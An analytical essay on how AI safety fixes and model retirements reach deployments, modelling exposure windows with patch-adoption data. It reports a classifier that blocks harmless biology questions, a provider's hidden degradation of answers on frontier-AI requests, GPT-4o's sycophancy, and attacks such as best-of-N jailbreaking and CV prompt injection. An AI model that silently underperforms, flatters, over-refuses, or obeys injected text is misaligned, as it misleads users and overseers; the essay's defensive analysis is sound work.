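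A hurried migration can also introduce new faults. In Kim's sample, 4.5% of commit messages mentioned a set of tests for the new model's answers. Newer models sometimes reject settings that the old one accepted, which developers notice because requests fail. They are less likely to notice if the new model handles a few kinds of CV worse than the old one. Newer models are also not always safer. For example, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was sycophantic.

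### The case for keeping old versions

Some integrators need time for those tests. In *Version (pinning) of the foundational model*, the financial software group FINOS recommends that companies require their suppliers to leave a model version unchanged until the customer has finished migrating. It also advises customers to test each new version and keep a way to go back. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications has good reason to want this, since a change in the model could change who gets a loan. But if every customer had such a contract, a flawed model would stay in service until the slowest customer had migrated.

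Researchers can't repeat an experiment on an old model or compare it with a new one once the old model is no longer available. This affects safety research too, such as measuring whether models have become easier or harder to jailbreak over time. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also lists other downsides of retiring models, including drawbacks for people who value a particular model, risks to AI safety and possible risks to the models' welfare.

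Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models available to the public again at some point. It is also exploring whether to keep selected models available, and has published guidance for people who have to move from one model to another. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

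The provider can protect an old model with its latest classifiers, but each extra version adds work. Anthropic, for example, would presumably have to train a separate linear probe for every old model it kept. A reasonable compromise would be to keep old versions only for approved researchers and for customers with a clear need, which would leave the provider far fewer accounts to monitor.

### One model on several platforms

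A model can retire on one service and remain in use on another:

| Model | Service | End of service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, snapshot of 6 August 2024 | Azure | 31 March 2026 |
| | OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 |
| | Azure, fine-tuned versions | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex with a ChatGPT subscription | By June 2026 |
| | OpenAI's API | 1 April 2027 |
| text-embedding-004 | Google's Gemini API | 14 January 2026 |
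| | Google's Vertex AI | 1 April 2027 |

The last model turns text into numbers for search and doesn't write answers, so it is of little use to someone looking for a jailbreak. It is included because its dates on the two services are more than a year apart, even though both belong to Google. The gap matters more for the GPT-4o snapshot. If someone had found a serious weakness in its weights in 2026, its retirement on Azure that March would have protected Azure's standard customers, but anyone with an OpenAI account could have kept using it for another nine and a half months.

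Claude's retirement dates also depend on who runs the service. Anthropic's dates apply to its API and to the versions of Claude it operates on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Amazon sets the dates for Bedrock, and Google sets them for the version it manages. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its API, but tells everyone on a cloud platform to check the dates themselves.

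Sometimes an integrator's customers must also change models themselves. Make sells a tool for connecting applications with little code, and its customers can add Claude to automated tasks. Before Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026, Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told customers to replace those models themselves, because any task that used them would fail. Make recommended Sonnet 4.6 in place of Sonnet 4. Anthropic now recommends Sonnet 5.5, so a customer who followed Make's notice is again on an older version.

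DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, gives its customers 14 days' notice before it retires a model. Halfway through, it removes the model from its control panel but leaves it working for programs that already use it. It may change these periods to fit the schedules of providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Even within one platform, new weights reach customers at different times. Azure usually offers a new model first in its Global Standard service and last to customers who need all processing in one region. It upgrades old deployments region by region. Its US government clouds don't offer every model, and usually support only one version at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. Customers with the strictest rules about where their data goes may therefore be among the last to get a model with better safety training.

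This fragmentation doesn't affect a fix to a classifier that every request passes through, but each platform may run its own checks and repair its own software. Even within one platform, Vertex AI, Google's repair of misrouted replies reached different groups of models on different days.

### Open-weight models and self-hosted servers

If the hiring tool's maker downloads an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma 3 and runs it on its own server, nobody outside the company can fix it. Google can publish better weights, but the old file stays on the server until someone replaces it. Google doesn't see the requests, so it can't add a classifier, limit how many requests a user sends or suspend an attacker's account. It may not know that the company has a copy, in which case it can't email a warning.

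The company running the server has to maintain each layer itself:

| Layer | What the developer can do | What the server's operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Publish a new version | Download it, test it and replace the old file |
| Program that runs the model, such as Ollama or vLLM | Publish a repaired release | Install it, or allow automatic updates where the program offers them |
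| Safety classifier | Publish one, as Meta did with Llama Guard | Install it, connect it to the model and keep it up to date |
| Access to the server | Choose safe defaults and publish instructions | Require a password or key, and keep strangers out |

Chenail-Larcher and colleagues also list Ollama and the model-sharing site Hugging Face among the services where a model name can lead to a newer version over time. On a self-hosted server, a new version has no effect until the server downloads it, so an operator who uses an undated name may believe the model is current when the file is a year old.

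When engineers fix a security bug in the program that runs the model, each operator of a self-hosted copy has to install the fix, as website owners had to do with SQL injection. If an operator leaves a server open to the internet without a password, anyone who finds it can use the model for free. If a stranger uses it to write malware, no provider can detect the pattern and close the account. A hosted service checks a key with every request, so a customer would have to leak a key to expose the model in the same way.

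Cloud platforms also host open-weight models, and they have some of the control over these hosted copies that a provider has over its own model. Microsoft retired the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 in favour of Llama 3.3. Its customers could no longer use the old versions on Azure, but anyone who had downloaded them could keep running them.

Self-hosting does have safety advantages. A careful operator can install a new classifier the same day without waiting for a provider, keep a version unchanged for research, and disconnect the server from the internet. But this work takes staff with time and skill, which a company that runs its own model mainly to save money may not have.

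### Fine-tuned versions of a repaired model

Many people don't run a developer's original weights but a version that they or someone else has fine-tuned. A repair to the original does not reach these versions automatically, and simple notation helps to explain why. Call the original weights W. Fine-tuning changes them by some amount D, so the fine-tuned model is W + D. If the developer later repairs the original by an amount R, there are now two models:

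repaired original = W + R,
fine-tuned version = W + D.

A model fine-tuned from the old weights doesn't include a repair later made to the original. Its owner can repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired original, which requires the training data and some computing time. The owner could also try adding the repair's weight changes directly to the fine-tuned model. This takes little computing, but it may not work, because the fine-tuning changes came from training on the old weights and may counteract the repair. Either way, the owner has to test the result, because fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the original has been repaired.

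Hosted models have the same difficulty, but the provider can at least set a time limit. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same day as the model they come from, while Microsoft lets some of them run much longer. The August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o retired on Azure in March 2026, but customers can deploy fine-tuned versions of it until October 2027. This spares them the costly migrations that Kim found among fine-tuned applications. It also lets weights derived from the snapshot stay in service for more than three years after the snapshot's release, although Microsoft can still change the filters around them. A fine-tuned version of an open-weight model running on someone's own server has no retirement date, and only its owner can add a filter.

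## How delay translates into exposure

A fine-tuned model on a company's own server may never get a repair that a provider could apply to its own servers in hours. The exposure window is a way to measure that difference. It runs from the time someone can first exploit a flaw until a given deployment has protection, and it has five stages:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the flaw | OpenAI took about three days to notice GPT-4o's sycophancy |
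| Triage | Staff reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is | Sangfor's staff spent about two hours confirming each threat and collecting examples |
| Building | Engineers make and test a fix | Sangfor's system took about 14 hours |
| Rollout | The provider installs the fix on its servers, or publishes it for others to install | Google repaired the last group of Vertex AI models 66 hours after the first |
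| Adoption | Integrators or users install the fix, turn it on or change a model name | In Kim's study, the median migration came 39 days after the old model had shut down |

A server-side fix removes only the delay while users and integrators install it. Microsoft's server-side repair of EchoLeak still took from January to May. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) puts the median time to create a patch for ordinary software at 34 days. A provider that runs the model centrally can look for misuse in its own traffic, which can help with detection, but engineers must still build a fix before the provider can deploy it.

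### Calculating the mean exposure

Let u(t) be the share of deployments that are still unprotected t days after the release of a fix. The mean added exposure, in days per deployment, is the area under that curve:

mean added exposure = ∫ u(t) dt, from t = 0 onwards.

For example, suppose four deployments get the fix after 0, 1, 3 and 8 days, an average of 3 days. Three-quarters of them are unprotected for the first day, half for the next two days and a quarter for the five days after that. The area is (0.75 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.25 × 5) = 3 days, the same as the average.

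Adoption is steady if half of the remaining deployments get the fix in every period of h days, the half-life. Then u(t) = 2^(−t/h), and the area is

h / ln 2 ≈ 1.44h.

The mean is longer than the half-life because a few deployments adopt very late.

As a hypothetical example, if a provider rolls out a server-side fix at a constant rate over two days, the share of deployments without it, u(t), falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. The area under that line, ½ × 2 × 1 = 1 day, is the mean exposure. If the fix is instead opt-in and the share without it halves every 30 days, the mean exposure is 30 / ln 2, or about 43 days. After 90 days, 12.5% of deployments still lack the fix.

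Now suppose that 90% of deployments get the server-side fix and 10% have to opt in. The overall mean is

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 43.3) ≈ 5.2 days,

and the opt-in tenth supplies about 83% of it. If the provider halved its rollout to one day, the overall mean would fall by 0.45 days. It would gain nearly as much, 0.42 days, by moving just one more deployment in every hundred from opt-in to server-side protection.

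Time spent on the earlier stages reduces the relative advantage of a server-side fix. If attackers can exploit the flaw during the 20 days the provider spends detecting it, triaging it and building a fix, mean exposure rises to 21 days for server-side protection and 63 days for opt-in. The gap is still 42 days, but opt-in deployments are now exposed for three times as long rather than 43 times as long.

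### Attackers who can choose a deployment

The mean delay across deployments describes the danger well when attackers can't choose which deployment they reach. But someone using a jailbreak to get harmful help can try one deployment after another until one works. Fixing 99 out of 100 deployments does little to stop him, so the danger lasts until the last deployment useful to him gets the fix.

If n deployments adopt independently and steadily, the expected wait for the last one is

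(h / ln 2) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

For 1,000 deployments and a half-life of 30 days, that is about 324 days, more than seven times the mean.

Even if integrators migrate quickly from a flawed snapshot, an attacker may not need their applications. He can request the snapshot through his own API account until the provider retires it or blocks the jailbreak with a classifier.

A deployment is useful to this attacker only if its model is capable enough and the application passes on what the model writes. A hiring tool that returns only a score out of ten would not help someone who wants malware, even if nobody ever patched it.

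With a prompt injection, the victim is usually the integrator's user, and the share of unprotected deployments matters much more. A job candidate who hides instructions in a CV normally can't choose which hiring tool an employer uses. If he applies to 200 employers and 12.5% of them have an unprotected tool, his instructions reach about 25 such tools. Halving the share halves that number, so each repair reduces the harm even while other deployments remain unprotected.

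For this purpose, u(t) should count people rather than applications. An integrator that serves half of all recruiters matters more than a hundred integrators with a few customers each, so a provider with limited staff should contact the largest integrators first. Doing so would achieve little against jailbreaks while any deployment useful to attackers remained vulnerable.

Some prompt injections fall between these cases. A thief who wants one company's files cares only about that company's deployment, and an attacker who can test many targets in advance can concentrate on the unprotected ones.

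### How quickly people install patches

Evidence about adoption is much better for ordinary software than for AI models. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson et al., 2015) followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers. It estimated the probability that a vulnerable computer was still unpatched after t days, which corresponds to u(t).

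Google's Chrome browser, which updates automatically, had the fastest adoption. Patches took a median of 15 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers, but 246 days to reach 90% and 447 days to reach 95%. If the number of unpatched computers had kept halving every 15 days, patches would have reached 90% in about 50 days.

The half-life formula would give Chrome a mean exposure of 22 days. The measured milestones imply a much higher figure. At least 50% of computers were unpatched for the first 15 days, at least 10% until day 246 and at least 5% until day 447, so the mean was at least

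(0.5 × 15) + (0.1 × 231) + (0.05 × 201) ≈ 41 days.

This estimate is rough because it combines milestones from many patches into one curve, but it shows how badly a calculation based only on the first half of adopters can underestimate exposure.

Many of the late copies were programs that people had installed but rarely opened. An earlier study of Chrome browsers in active use found that 97% had updated within 21 days. Rarely used copies may still be unsafe. Nappa and colleagues demonstrated attacks that opened an old, forgotten copy of a program even when the user had a patched one. Similarly, someone looking for a weak endpoint may find an abandoned AI application, even though it has no users to harm.

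The 30-day half-life in the illustrative case is plausible for servers. Nappa and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 6.3 days for a 2002 flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and 20 to 30 days for a broader group of remotely exploitable flaws.

More recent figures are no better. The security company Qualys analysed more than a billion patching records for Verizon's annual report on data breaches (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The records cover flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. With steady adoption, 35% would mean a half-life of about 18 days.

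But adoption did not continue steadily. About 9% of instances had no near-term prospect of a fix. If 9% of deployments never adopt, the area under u(t) is infinite, so the mean is finite only if it is calculated up to a cutoff date. Over one year, that 9% alone would add about 33 days to the mean. For a hosted model, the cutoff is the date the model is retired.

Abbasi blames volume more than slower work. Instances rose 78% in a year, while the median time from detecting one to closing it stayed at nine days. Qualys sells products meant to speed up patching, so it has an interest in this explanation.

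Verizon's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, also has figures for whole organisations: the median time to fully patch a vulnerability rose from 32 to 43 days, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities, down from 38%. The 43 days match the illustrative case only by coincidence. Verizon's figure is a median, and with steady adoption it would imply a mean of 62 days.

Integrators may be slower still, because they have to change their own product to use someone else's fix. Developers of Java packages in the Maven repository are in a similar position, since their packages often depend on other people's. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) found that these developers took a median of 151 days to adopt an available fix. If the opt-in tenth had a half-life of 151 days, the overall mean in the illustrative case would rise from 5.2 days to about 23.

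### A falling curve without any patching

Self-hosted AI models provide the most direct evidence, and they also show that a falling u(t) can be misleading. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find publicly reachable servers running Ollama, the program for self-hosting models. In seven months, the share of servers running a version with a particular token-theft flaw fell from 55% to 24%. If operators had patched steadily, that would be a half-life of a little under six months.

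The share of vulnerable servers fell mainly because old servers went offline and new ones arrived with newer software. The study tracked individual internet addresses that had been running versions affected by one of five flaws. By the end, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, depending on the flaw, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. A server that moved to a new address and upgraded would count as a disappearance, so the true upgrade rate may be somewhat higher.

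New servers can also start out with old software. The share of servers vulnerable to a 2024 flaw that let attackers run their own code rose from 7.9% to 9.3% during the year, although a fix had been available from the start. The steady-adoption formula cannot describe this increase because its u(t) can only fall.

On the last day of the study, about 16,000 of these servers were reachable. Most are probably of little use to someone seeking dangerous help. The most common model, SmolLM2, has only 135 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The servers are more useful to someone who wants free computing power or access to the machine itself.

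### When the attacks start

Exposure matters only once attackers are exploiting the flaw. If attacks begin well after the release of a fix, early adopters are never at risk, and only the later part of the area under u(t) counts. If attacks begin before the release, every deployment is exposed for the whole interval.

Attacks have been starting much earlier. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, estimates the mean time to exploit at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. Applying these figures to the illustrative case gives the following mean exposure to actual attacks:

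| When attacks start | Server-side fix | Opt-in fix |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days after release | 0 days | 10 days |
| On the day of release | 1 day | 43 days |
| 7 days before release | 8 days | 50 days |

The same slow adoption causes five times as much exposure under 2025 conditions as under 2018 conditions. Server-side deployments are also more exposed, and a faster rollout could remove at most one of their eight days of exposure.

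The average of −7 days may not represent a typical flaw, because a few extreme cases can shift a mean a long way. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a study in which the median time until someone published an exploit was 2 days and the mean was 91. The paper also reports that public evidence gave dates for both exploitation and a patch for only 590 of 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities.

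Excluding unreliable dates and pairs whose order was unclear left 59 cases in which the patch date came after the exploitation date, by a median of 7.6 days, and 307 in which it came before. Even these dates are weak evidence. Most of the exploitation dates are when a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after attacks began. Many of the patch dates come from a distributor such as Red Hat, which may release a fix months after the original developer does.

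The evidence is firmer that attackers often exploit flaws before a fix exists. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 90 such flaws, known as zero-days, in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Nappa and colleagues found that when an exploit appeared, the median share of computers with a patch was at most 14%.

None of these figures covers jailbreaks. Defenders probably have even less time to respond to those, because a published jailbreak usually includes the working prompt, while an attacker who reads about a software flaw often still has to write code to exploit it.

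### SharePoint in July 2025

Companies that use Microsoft's SharePoint to share documents can run SharePoint Server on their own premises or use SharePoint Online, which Microsoft runs as part of Microsoft 365. In July 2025, attackers broke into many on-premises servers, while customers of the online service had nothing to repair.

Researchers had discovered the original flaw in May, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said attacks began on 7 July, a day before Microsoft's monthly updates. He suspected that details had leaked from a programme through which Microsoft gives security companies advance notice of flaws. If he was right, the advance notice helped attackers start before the fix was released.

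Microsoft acknowledged in *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) that its 8 July updates had only "partially addressed" the vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting. Palo Alto Networks' *Active Exploitation of Microsoft SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts the company saw against the remaining flaw to 17 July. The attackers tested servers that morning and began exploiting them less than two hours later, apparently from a prepared list. By 21 July, Microsoft had published full fixes for all supported versions.

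Customers then had to install the updates, replace the cryptographic keys on their servers and restart the web server software. Without new keys, an attacker who had copied the old ones could get back in after the update. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) told operators who could not turn on a malware-scanning feature to disconnect public-facing servers until mitigations were available.

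Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited the flaw before the full patches were released and three more did so afterwards. The later groups still had targets because some organizations were slow to install the patches. SecurityWeek lists the flaw among the three vulnerabilities that attackers most often used to gain access in Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

Meanwhile, SMU (2025), a university in Texas that used SharePoint Online, told its users that neither they nor its data were at risk, and credited Microsoft's cloud teams with handling patches. Microsoft says only that SharePoint Online "is not impacted". The case shows how much work on-premises customers had to do after the fix existed, and how attackers used the delay. It doesn't show that Microsoft patched its own servers faster than customers patched theirs, because the online service may never have contained the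 flaw. On-premises customers faced a similar emergency a year later, when attackers exploited other SharePoint flaws, according to Field Effect's *Microsoft July 2026 Patch Tuesday Addresses Exploited SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2026).

### Where the model fails

The calculation treats a deployment as fully exposed before a fix and fully protected after it. That suits a repaired proxy, but not a repair to a model's behaviour or SharePoint's incomplete update. If a fix still lets through a share r of attacks, the effective exposure at time t is

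u(t) + r × (1 − u(t)).

If a server-side fix blocks 99% of attempts (r = 0.01), the remaining 1% adds the equivalent of about 3.6 days of full exposure over a year, more than three times as much as the two-day rollout. Attackers can also retry, which makes that 1% more useful to them than this average implies. Speeding up the rollout of a weak fix therefore reduces exposure less than one might expect.

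A new variant of an attack can reopen the flaw in every deployment at once, so the time taken to close one variant doesn't measure this repeated exposure. Classifiers also block unfamiliar variants less reliably than familiar ones. Suppose a new variant appears every 30 days and the provider releases a fix for it immediately. With the two-day rollout, about 3% of deployments on average lack the latest fix. With opt-in adoption and a 30-day half-life, about 72% lack it, even if each update includes all earlier fixes, because only half of the deployments have caught up when the next variant arrives.

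Nappa and colleagues point out that a patched computer becomes vulnerable again if its owner installs an old copy of the program. A provider can cause the same problem for all its users by rolling a model back to a version that predates a safety fix.

Finally, a flaw that nobody detects has no release date from which to measure u(t). Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study of 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before public disclosure. Someone eventually found those flaws, but a private jailbreak or a Whisper Leak attack may never appear in any data.

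Better detection may therefore reduce exposure more than faster adoption. In the illustrative case, giving the last tenth of deployments the server-side fix would cut the overall mean by 4.2 days. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, finding it ten days sooner would cut the mean by ten days.

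## What central control costs the people who build on it

A server-side fix closes a safety gap quickly because integrators don't have to install it. For the same reason, they can't test it first, postpone it or refuse it. If a provider makes its biology classifier stricter overnight, a hiring tool built on the model may stop assessing virologists the next morning, even though the tool's code, prompts and model name haven't changed.

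### Changes that arrive without warning

Developers usually choose when to adopt a new version of a software library and can test it first. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that they have no such choice with a hosted model, because the provider can change the weights, safety policies and servers behind the same API address. An application may then give less accurate answers, refuse requests it used to accept or produce output that other programs can't read. For example, the hiring tool may stop working if its code expects a bare number and the model starts writing "Score: 8".

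Integrators often can't tell whether anything has changed. In *Updates to content filtering?*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Donoher (2025) describes an application that used GPT-4 on Azure to turn incident reports into structured data. In July, one prompt triggered the self-harm filter about 60% of the time, possibly because the reports described injuries. A few weeks later, the same prompt passed consistently with the same settings. Donoher asked for a record of changes to the filter, since another silent change could bring the problem back. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft publishes no such changelog. Neither spoke for Microsoft, so the exchange doesn't establish that the filter had changed.

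The day after Claude Fable 5 was released, a journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?", and the question triggered a switch to a weaker model. Fable 5 answered normally by the time the newsletter published *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. In an unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, Fable 5's safety classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology. The tester chose several subjects because they were close to dangerous ones, so this rate doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless questions in everyday use. The tester also warns that the classifier may change at any time, which would make the figures obsolete.

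Integrators can run their own regular tests, but small tests miss a lot. Suppose the share of CVs that the classifier wrongly blocks rises tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%. A daily test on 100 fixed CVs would have only about a 39% chance of including any that the new classifier wrongly blocks. Counting refusals in real traffic works better for a large integrator. Out of 10,000 CVs a month, the number wrongly blocked would rise from about 5 to about 50, though by then the classifier would already have blocked those candidates' CVs.

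Losing the whole model is much easier to notice, as when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026. An integrator can prepare by testing a second provider's model, but must then maintain prompts and tests for both.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, some of its safeguards gave users no sign that they were active. These safeguards applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Anthropic disclosed them in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety and abilities.

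Anthropic soon replaced that passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the original wording. If a request touched on cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 openly handed it to Claude Opus 4.8. For frontier AI development, Fable 5 would still answer, only less effectively, and the user would not find out. The passage named three possible methods:

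- Prompt modification changes the text the model receives.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights to alter the model's behaviour without retraining all of it.

Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. The company estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

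Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned", and said he could no longer trust it for his own work. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would help people who say that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

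Hidden safeguards also make a model hard to evaluate. Suppose a researcher gives Fable 5 100 programming problems, 20 of them about training large models. If it normally solves 80% and a hidden safeguard halves its success on those 20, its score falls from 80 to 72. The researcher would publish 72 as a measure of the model's ability, with no way to discover the mistake. With a visible fallback, the researcher can report the affected problems separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) does something similar for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of its attempts falling back to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88%.

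Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the release. Fortune and WIRED quoted its admission that "We made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from ClaudeDevs, the company's X account for developers. The changelog of the revised system card links to a post from that account. Anthropic wrote that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives.

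This argument has some merit. A visible block, like the notices OpenAI shows in Codex, reveals which prompts trigger the classifier, so the provider has to block a wider range of requests around the ones it is worried about. But someone whose harmless request triggers a hidden safeguard gets no message, so she doesn't know to rephrase the question, complain or use another model. Outsiders would also struggle to check the claim of "very few false positives". Because nobody knows which requests make up the 0.03%, anyone who gets a poor answer about machine learning may suspect the safeguard. The critics were right to object to the secrecy, even if the visible version blocks more people. Anthropic warned Fortune that users might see more false positives, but it gave no figure.

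The revised system card refers to the version of the hidden safeguards that "we launched" and says the company has since replaced it, although some accounts describe the safeguards as only a plan. The card also says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which suggests that weakening a single skill while a model is running can easily have side effects. Anthropic also saw apparent distress in the model with those prototypes, but says the launched version did not cause it.

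Since the reversal, Anthropic has handled these requests as openly as those about cybersecurity and biology, but the restriction remains. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it, and Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully repair trust. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the secrecy a serious mistake but thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep others from using the model for frontier development.

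### Evidence on behavioural drift

Researchers had been trying to measure unannounced changes long before Fable 5. The best-known early attempt is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two of their tests were mathematical. One asked whether a number was prime, and the other asked how many "happy numbers", defined by a simple rule about their digits, fell in a given range. The later edition of the study reports these results:

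| Share of correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prime numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prime numbers | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, happy numbers | 30.6% | 48.2% |

Many readers took the GPT-4 results as proof that the model was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that the first edition of the study had tested only prime numbers. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. The apparent drop in accuracy came mostly from a change in which answer the model guessed.

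Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers, so that half of the numbers were prime. A model that always answers "composite" gets 50%, which explains the June score. The March version scored 84%, but more than half of the composite numbers in the range they used are even, and it could recognise those. It did badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which had excluded numbers with small factors. The March version was probably better than the June version at the easy cases, but little evidence suggests that either could reliably do the hard ones.

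Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which comes mostly from the long first stage of training, from behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change a lot. The study counted the June version's code as a failure if it came with extra text, even if the code was correct. That result is little evidence about GPT-4's programming ability, but an application that ran the output directly would still have broken, and the two critics agree that such drift makes reliable products hard to build. Zou himself told Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

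Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so they measured what happens when an alias moves from one snapshot to another. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes to models whose names stayed the same. Every hour, they sent each model the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. They recorded the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely next tokens.

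These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over several requests in each of two periods. If a_i and b_i are the averages for token i in the first and second period, and n is the number of different tokens, the difference between the periods is

S = (|a_1 − b_1| + |a_2 − b_2| + … + |a_n − b_n|) / n.

They then repeatedly shuffled all the requests into two random groups and calculated S each time. If the real S is larger than nearly all the shuffled values, chance is an unlikely explanation. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Monitoring one model hourly for a year costs about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for an earlier method.

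Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (models as served by a particular company) from ten companies for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes among the 147 endpoints run by six of those companies, a little over one per endpoint per year of monitoring. Most of the six mainly host open-weight models that others developed, so the rate may not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. The method also can't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or different hardware.

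Only 23% of the endpoints that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a way to detect model changes without them, using prompts whose answers change noticeably when the model changes even slightly, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah et al., 2026) monitored one model on several hosting services and found that its behaviour was much more stable on some than on others.

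These tools are likely to miss many changes to safeguards. If a provider makes its biology classifier stricter, the model's response to the letter "x" stays the same. To notice the change, an integrator needs test prompts near the boundary of what the classifier allows, and only the provider knows exactly where that boundary is.

Drift also makes research harder to repeat. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) asks whether a dated name such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` still refers to the configuration evaluated a month earlier. Suppose one team finds that a jailbreak works 20% of the time, and another later gets 2% on the same snapshot. The provider may have improved a classifier in between, or the second team may have carried out the attack badly. Without a record of the safeguards in use on each date, neither team can tell why the results differ.

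### Why monitoring needs access to traffic

Providers also need to see what their customers send, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. A provider that checks each request and immediately discards it may never notice the pattern.

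From 9 June 2026, Anthropic therefore let organisations with zero data retention agreements use Fable 5 or similar models only if Anthropic or their cloud platform could keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. By default, no Anthropic employee can read this data. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

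Even with these limits, the rule was a problem for organisations with strict duties of confidentiality, such as banks and law firms. It could also conflict with integrators' own promises. If the hiring tool's maker had promised employers that nobody would store their candidates' CVs, it would have had to give up either the new model or the promise.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a system that would let companies use these models without Anthropic storing their data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks.

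A customer can keep its activity records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen login details. They send any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic says its employees don't need to review anything.

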